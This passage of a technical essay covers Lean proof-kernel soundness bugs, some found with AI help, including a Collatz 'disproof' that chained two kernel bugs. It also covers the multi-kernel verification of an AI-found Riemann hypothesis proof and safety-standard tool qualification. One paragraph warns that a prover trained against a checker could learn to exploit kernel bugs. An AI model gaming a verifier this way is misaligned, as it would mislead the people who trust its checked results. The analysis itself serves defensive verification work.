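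On 22 July, four months after Lean's clean result, its developers fixed a soundness bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026). Exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Lean proofs can contain programs, because many search procedures are written in Lean, but a malicious program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

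For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. The Lean Language Reference explains that comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code should do no damage. It then exports the proof as plain data, which the kernel checks outside the sandbox. The first July bug did not affect comparator.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains what happened next in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. The kernel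 had omitted a type check when handling nested data types, which are types defined using other types that contain them. De Moura describes this as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel lacked, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had its own bug in a different place. The disproof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

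The reports led to a wider search. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list three soundness fixes besides the two from July, as well as several changes that make the kernel less likely to accept a false proof. One of the three bugs could let a false proof pass comparator unless an external checker such as nanoda also ran.

A fault outside the kernel can look just as bad to a user. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It includes a screenshot of Lean 4.33.1 showing a nonsensical proof of the theorem with the blue check marks that normally mean the kernel has accepted a proof. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text strings, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

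### The case for several kernels

De Moura had long wanted other people to write kernels for Lean. Lean slides from June 2026 list three independent kernels besides the official C++ one and invite anyone to build another. The argument is that two programs written separately, in different languages, should have different bugs, so a false proof that one accepts will fail in the other. According to the entry for comparator in Reservoir, Lean's package index, a user who runs only the official kernel has to assume that it is correct, while a user who also runs the nanoda kernel only has to assume that at least one of the two is.

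Seven weeks later, neither was. De Moura thinks that independent checking still works, because the Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. He is right about independent checking, up to a point. The latest nanoda rejected the disproof, so an up-to-date user would have had a warning, but that protection was only a week old.

The disproof also reveals a weakness in the argument about different bugs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, an article in the Hindustan Times, argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. The two bugs in July were indeed unrelated. That would have been enough to guard against an honest mistake, because a mistake that hits one bug is very unlikely to hit the other too. But a deliberate attack can combine two unrelated bugs in a single proof.

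### When independent checks fail together

Kernels can also share a bug, most obviously when one copies code from another. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same Collatz bug as the official Lean kernel because its handling of data types is a port of the official code.

Proof checkers can also share a specification. In January 2026, Breitner wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive that he expected more cases where it was unclear whether the official kernel's behaviour was an implementation choice or a requirement for every checker. A developer who settles such questions by imitating the official kernel may copy its mistakes.

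The site Lean Kernel Arena tests for both problems. In late November 2026 it ran 36 checkers, including some written in COBOL and TeX, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. It also ran them on 30 corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject. The official kernel and 26 others accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some declined to judge a few. The other nine accepted at least one. Six of them, including Rust and Fortran versions of a checker called nanoclo and two versions of another called metalean, accepted the same invalid proof. Rewriting a checker in a new language therefore does not make it independent if the design stays the same.

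A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because developers can download most of the tests and fix their checkers until they pass. It mainly shows that a checker avoids known faults.

AI authorship may become another common cause. Claude Code wrote one of the six, vow-lean-kernel, in Vow, a new programming language designed for AI agents. According to its description, the kernel is sound by construction on what it accepts, yet it accepted two of the invalid proofs. If developers have the same model write several kernels, those kernels may contain the same misunderstandings, as Philipp's checkers might.

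The most worrying possibility is that a prover rewarded for passing the check learns to exploit bugs in the kernel, as it might exploit bugs in a solver. A single way to prove False would earn the reward on every problem, so training could strongly reinforce it. Requiring two kernels to agree makes such an exploit harder to find but rewards the kind of proof that Kumar published. A sensible precaution is to keep one kernel out of training and proof search and use it only for final acceptance, so that no model has had a chance to optimise against it.

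People disagree about how likely such a proof is to escape notice. In *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug? A Wager* (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong bets that within a year an incorrect Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. The Collatz disproof fell far short of that, since anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see the trick. But Kumar was not trying to hide the trick. He used the disproof to publicise his company, which builds on Candle, a verified proof checker he helped to write. A trick hidden in millions of lines of machine-written proof would be much harder to spot.

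### Isabelle's record

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz affair with a post on his blog Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?* Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types, and the July bug was in the code for those rules. Isabelle's standard logic instead constructs data types outside the kernel from simpler definitions, so a mistake in the construction code normally makes a construction fail and cannot produce a false theorem.

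Isabelle has had soundness bugs, as Paulson admits: "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a fix for a bug that let Isabelle accept certain circular definitions that led to a contradiction. In the mailing list argument that followed, Tjark Weber raised the broader concern, in a thread with the Isabelle developer Makarius, that Isabelle and other proof assistants had developed among users who typically acted in good faith.

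This limits what an engineer can learn from their records. Decades of honest use are good evidence that honest users will rarely prove something false by accident, but much weaker evidence about a prover that searches for bugs. Lean's record had the same limitation until July. Isabelle's simpler logic is a good reason to prefer it for checking something as important as a certificate checker, but the number of bugs found in each system is not, because nobody has searched them all equally hard.

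### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hardest test of this approach came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof had 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days, and Alpöge himself did not yet understand all of its arguments, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. Everyone therefore had to rely on machines to check it.

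The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* ("Claude takes on Riemann") lists the four things they checked. The other details here come from accounts of their statement and of a log kept by MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland.

| Question | How people checked it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | They inspected the definition already in Mathlib | Yes |
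| Does the code compile? | Sutherland and dozens of others compiled all the files | No errors |
| Does the proof establish that statement? | Two separate tools compared the five main theorems with the intended ones | All five matched |
| Is every step valid? | Several kernels checked the proof | All accepted it |

Sutherland also listed the axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones. The kernel Nanoda accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes, and another kernel, con-leche, accepted it in just over three minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) ("Proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with Claude and verified in Lean"). Lean4lean reached a computation limit on five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

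This is a much stronger check than the one Kumar's disproof passed in July, for two reasons. The kernels worked from an inert export, so code hidden in Alpöge's files could not interfere with them. Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to the statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such kernels are very new. As of January, nobody had yet formalised a proof that Lean's logic is sound, according to the abstract of the talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026).

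The verified kernel con-leche is itself written in Lean, which brings back the regress of checking the checker. Its code is one of the Arena's test files, and the official kernel, nanoda and most of the other leading checkers accept it, so confidence in con-leche does not rest on con-leche alone. Some assumption always remains, however, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron, have identical scores in the Arena, which suggests that they are closely related, so nanoda's agreement adds more confidence in con-leche than con-ron's does.

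The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct beyond reasonable doubt, but an engineer should not expect the same assurance for software from the same tools. Mathlib already held a trusted version of the statement, as it did for the genuine Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but most software has no such trusted statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) ("Lean community certifies proof of the Riemann hypothesis") reports that the communities confirmed that the proved statement matches Mathlib's exactly. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, but the specification of a braking controller has few known equivalents to test.

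### Accepting a proof

The Lean Language Reference separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. The steps below are for Lean proofs of that kind, but most apply to other proof assistants too.

1. **Pin the versions.** The proof should come as a complete project that records exactly which versions of Lean and its libraries it uses, so that other people can compile it themselves, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises. The checkers are a different matter. They should be the latest versions, since a week-old nanoda accepted the Collatz disproof. When developers announce a soundness fix, the team should check the proof again.

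2. **List the axioms.** The command `#print axioms` shows everything the theorem assumes. Only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are standard. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof has a gap somewhere, possibly in a theorem it depends on. A name containing `_native` means that Lean ran compiled code and took the result on trust, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. External kernels cannot check that step.

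3. **Run a second kernel.** Someone other than the prover should write the theorem statement in a separate file, in a trusted environment. Comparator can then check the submitted proof against it, and its `--paranoid` option uses several independently written kernels. A kernel that declines the proof or runs out of time has not accepted it. At least one kernel should share no code with the official one, and ideally none of the AI systems that produced the proof will have practised on it.

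4. **Read the theorem statement.** The reader has to follow every definition it uses down to ones that are already trusted, and look out for custom notation, which can make a familiar symbol mean something else. It also helps to prove a few easy consequences that ought to hold and to confirm that the assumptions can all be true together. If the statement is about a program, someone must also establish that the program in the theorem is the one that will run.

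## Having the tool and its result accepted by a safety assessor

In regulated industries, even a component with a checked proof can go into service only after a safety assessor independent of the developers accepts the evidence that it meets the industry's standards. If a solver or proof checker produced some of that evidence, the assessor also has to judge the tool. Tool qualification is the evidence that a standard requires before a tool's output may replace a manual check.

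### What the assessor needs to know

The assessor needs to know what the tool's output replaces, what happens if the output is wrong, and what would catch the error. For example, when a solver checks a railway interlocking, a wrong "unsat" does little harm if the engineers still carry out every manual check and test as carefully as before. If they drop some tests because of the solver's result, the same wrong answer could let two trains onto one section of track, and there may be nothing left to catch the mistake.

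The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI-based tools. A tool may need no qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the required level of qualification should match the risk.

### How the standards grade tools

In aviation, DO-178C is the standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers tool qualification. DO-330 has five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the level depends on what the tool can do wrong:

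| Possible error | Example | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool puts a fault into the aircraft's software | A program that generates code | TQL-1 |
| The tool misses a fault, and its result also justifies dropping other checks | A solver whose proof replaces some tests | TQL-4 |
| The tool misses a fault, but the other checks remain | A solver that automates one review | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the applicant mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs in the setting where it is used. TQL-4 adds evidence about the tool's development. Another supplement, DO-333, lets formal proof replace some reviews and tests. The applicant must justify that the method is sound, state its assumptions, and still run some tests on the real hardware.

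IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that operates continuously, SIL 4 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours (about 11,400 years). No realistic test programme could demonstrate such a low rate, so proof is attractive.

Railways use the same levels. EN 50128 was long their standard for signalling software, and MathWorks' *Railway Systems* explains that EN 50716:2023 replaced both it and the standard for software on trains. IEC 61508 and the railway standards sort tools into three classes:

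- **T1:** the tool's output does not feed into the running program. A text editor for design documents is an example.
- **T2:** the tool can miss a fault but cannot create one, like a solver used for verification.
- **T3:** the tool can create a fault, like a compiler.

For a T2 tool, EN 50128 requires the developer to justify the choice, identify how the output could be wrong and explain what would prevent or catch the error. Only T3 tools face the heavier requirement of evidence that the output is correct or that failures are detected. A solver stays in T2 even if its proof replaces tests, whereas DO-178C would move it to a stricter level. A railway assessor therefore has to find out separately which checks the team has dropped.

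ISO 26262, the standard for cars, rates a tool on whether its malfunction could introduce a fault or fail to detect one and, if so, on how confident the team is of preventing or detecting the malfunction. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1, which needs no qualification. Medium confidence gives level 2, and anything lower gives level 3. For level 3 tools used on the most dangerous functions, the standard recommends validating the tool or using one developed to a safety standard more strongly than relying on a record of earlier use.

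### An interlocking with and without a certificate

Suppose a team wants a solver's proof to replace some of an interlocking's tests. The table shows how the solver would likely be treated under the railway standard, and under the other two standards if it were verifying software for a car or an aircraft.

| Standard | "Unsat" alone | "Unsat" with a separately checked certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
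| EN 50716 | T2; the remaining tests or a second solver must catch a wrong answer | Still T2, but the proof checker catches a wrong answer |
| ISO 26262 | Level 3, unless later tests would probably expose the error | Level 1 for the solver |
| DO-178C | TQL-4, because the proof replaces other checks | Possibly no qualification for the solver |

In the right-hand column, the proof checker needs qualification instead of the solver. This is preferable because the checker is much simpler and the team can update the solver without qualifying it again.

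No certificate covers the formulas or the safety properties, so the assessor still needs separate evidence for them. Darbari and colleagues noted in 2009 that a solver's developers typically wrote its checker too, which could hide bugs. A checker may reject a certificate because of a fault in the certificate or a format it cannot handle, so a rejection does not show that the interlocking is unsafe.

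### Certificate checking at Swansea and Siemens

A well-documented example comes from Swansea University and the railway supplier Siemens Mobility. In *Applying Verified Z3 Proof Checking to Ladder Logic Verification of Railway Interlockings*, Bryant, Setzer and colleagues describe a checker for the certificates that Z3 produces. They tested it on an industrial interlocking with 75,000 true-or-false variables and 12,000 rungs. Rungs are the individual rules in ladder logic, a graphical language for industrial controllers.

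| Method | Certificates | Steps in each | Average time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction | 6 | about 29,000 | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Bounded model checking | 13 | more than 500,000 | 7 hours 50 minutes |

The checker accepted all 19. The certificates from bounded checking had at least 17 times as many steps but took about 166 times as long to check, so whether checking is practical depends largely on the proof method.

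The aim is to make the checker part of a set of tools certified for SIL 4, but it is not ready. In Rocq, the researchers verified the part that checks unit propagation and extracted the running program from it. That program does not yet fully check the steps that convert formulas into clauses, such as the one that turns the junction's first rule into three clauses. A verified checker for those steps exists only as a prototype in another proof assistant, Agda. These steps make up 18 of the 34 in the certificate for the small interlocking that the researchers published as an example. The translation of the interlocking into z3's input is also unverified.

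For now, an assessor could reasonably accept such a result as additional assurance but not as a reason to drop tests. Bryant and colleagues do not propose dropping any tests. In their process, an interlocking moves on to the usual industrial testing only after z3 has returned "unsat" and the checker has accepted the certificate.

Philipp handles unjustified steps more openly. When the extended version of z3 cannot justify a step, it marks that step as a hole in the certificate. The checker identifies which steps the final contradiction depends on. An assessor should reject the certificate if any of those steps is a hole, but holes elsewhere do not affect the result.

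### Approval of a whole tool

A supplier can instead have a certification body approve the whole tool. According to the supplier's entry in the catalogue of UNIFE, the European rail industry's association, TÜV NORD has certified the formal verification tool Prover Certifier as a T2 tool for SIL 4 under EN 50128 and EN 50716. The supplier also says in Railway Technology that the tool minimises the need for testing and code review, so its output replaces other checks. By contrast, the SafeCap checks that Iliasov and colleagues described in 2021 only supplemented manual checks and tests.

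Approval applies only under stated conditions. For example, CodeSecure's *CodeSonar Static Analysis Tool* (2023), the certificate for a program analyzer, approves the analyzer as T2 for SIL 4 only if engineers follow the constraints and assumptions in the tool's user and safety manuals. It also gives a date for the next audit. An assessor should therefore compare the project's version and settings with those in the approval. This matters for solvers because many of their bugs appear only with unusual options, as the fuzzing results showed.

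### What a neural component has to show

With ordinary software, an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. EASA notes that the behaviour of a learned component may be hard to describe this way. The agency therefore wants evidence about how the developers chose and labelled the training data, whether the data represent real conditions, and how well the network handles new or disturbed inputs. It also expects a realistic role for people and monitoring for declining performance after deployment.

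For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) similarly calls for a structured safety argument that covers the data as well as the trained model. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI in safety systems generally, divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods that are available, and Class III has no known adequate set of methods. The report also describes supervising an AI component with a simpler one, as a run-time monitor does.

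Most of this guidance was written for machine learning, and official guidance on symbolic AI is only now arriving. EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will extend them to knowledge-based and hybrid systems later. The third issue of the agency's concept paper, a guidance document that EASA (2026) released for comment in June, already adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. In September, EASA was still working towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

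According to mefby's *EASA AI Concept Paper*, an unofficial summary, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI, in which an engine draws its own conclusions from a knowledge base, from programs whose every rule is hand-written into the code. The braking monitor around a neural planner would therefore probably count as ordinary software, while the planner would need the evidence required for AI.

### Rule-based systems under the EU AI Act

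The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explicitly include logic- and knowledge-based methods. They give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example, so MYCIN would count as AI. A system does not have to learn after deployment to qualify.

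The definition excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined only by people. The final guidelines of July 2025 also exclude systems that speed up or approximate established mathematical optimisation methods. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*, which describes the February 2025 version, lists basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction as further exclusions.

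This distinction is hard to apply to the rule base for the pressurised tank. People wrote all three rules, which suggests that the rule base is not AI, but an inference engine chains them together, which suggests that it is. If a programmer wrote the same rules as three "if" statements, the pump would stop in the same cases, and the program would probably fall outside the Act. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on a legal blog, also found the guidelines' treatment of expert systems unclear. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

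Counting as AI matters most if the system is also "high-risk", for instance because it is a safety component of a regulated product. A solver that engineers use only during design is not part of the product, so these rules are unlikely to apply to it directly. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
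| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and some critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities face further requirements.

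The Act applies to aircraft, cars and railways mainly through their own industries' laws. The Omnibus also took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026). A manufacturer of warehouse robots should therefore start with the machinery rules.

### Clinical decision support in the United States

US law is less concerned with how medical software reaches its advice than with whether a clinician can check it. Decision support software is not a medical device, and so escapes regulation as one, if it meets four conditions:

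1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration's current interpretation is its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. It replaced a version issued three weeks earlier, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Critics had said the 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

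Under the new guidance, software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options is still a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did. But meningitis can kill within hours, so MYCIN's advice on it might not qualify. The FDA considers the fourth condition unmet for urgent decisions because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning.

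Whether a program is regulated also depends on the type of data it uses. A program that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor is regulated, while one that uses a single laboratory glucose result may not be. Software that advises patients directly also counts as a device.

A learned system can meet the fourth condition if its supplier explains in plain language how it works, which data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. A chain of rules makes the review easier but does not guarantee an exemption. The FDA also lists drug-interaction warnings and reminders for preventive care among the functions that can be exempt. When they are exempt, hospitals have to find failures such as Boston's missing lead-test reminders themselves.

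### Merit or familiarity

Certification affects which technique engineers choose. A short hand-written rule fits the existing standards, while regulators are still defining what evidence a neural network needs. The standards may favour symbolic methods on their merits, since an assessor can read a rule, trace it to a requirement and check a proof that covers every input in the model. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at SIL 4, where testing is least able to provide the evidence.

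The other explanation is that they favour whatever assessors already know. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has an entry for AI, "artificial intelligence – fault correction", and does not recommend it at SIL 2 or above, so a developer who uses it at those levels has to justify the choice. The entry describes AI whose rules people might derive from the specification and check against it. That is much closer to an expert system than to a neural network, so symbolic AI had no general advantage there. EASA likewise treats inference engines as needing new guidance, even if people can read every rule they use.

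Familiarity also affects the choice of tools. Bryant and colleagues' industrial partner required them to use z3 because of its certification status. ISO 26262 accepts earlier use as one source of confidence in a tool, but earlier use is weak evidence that a solver is sound, because users rarely notice a wrong "unsat".

Assessors have good reason to prefer simple rules to neural networks in the parts of a system that must never fail. Their caution about inference engines and their preference for established solvers come more from familiarity than from merit. A new solver can still be accepted if it produces a certificate for each answer that is checked separately, because the assessor then doesn't have to rely on the solver's reputation. Similarly, a run-time monitor can reduce what engineers have to prove to the assessor about a neural network.
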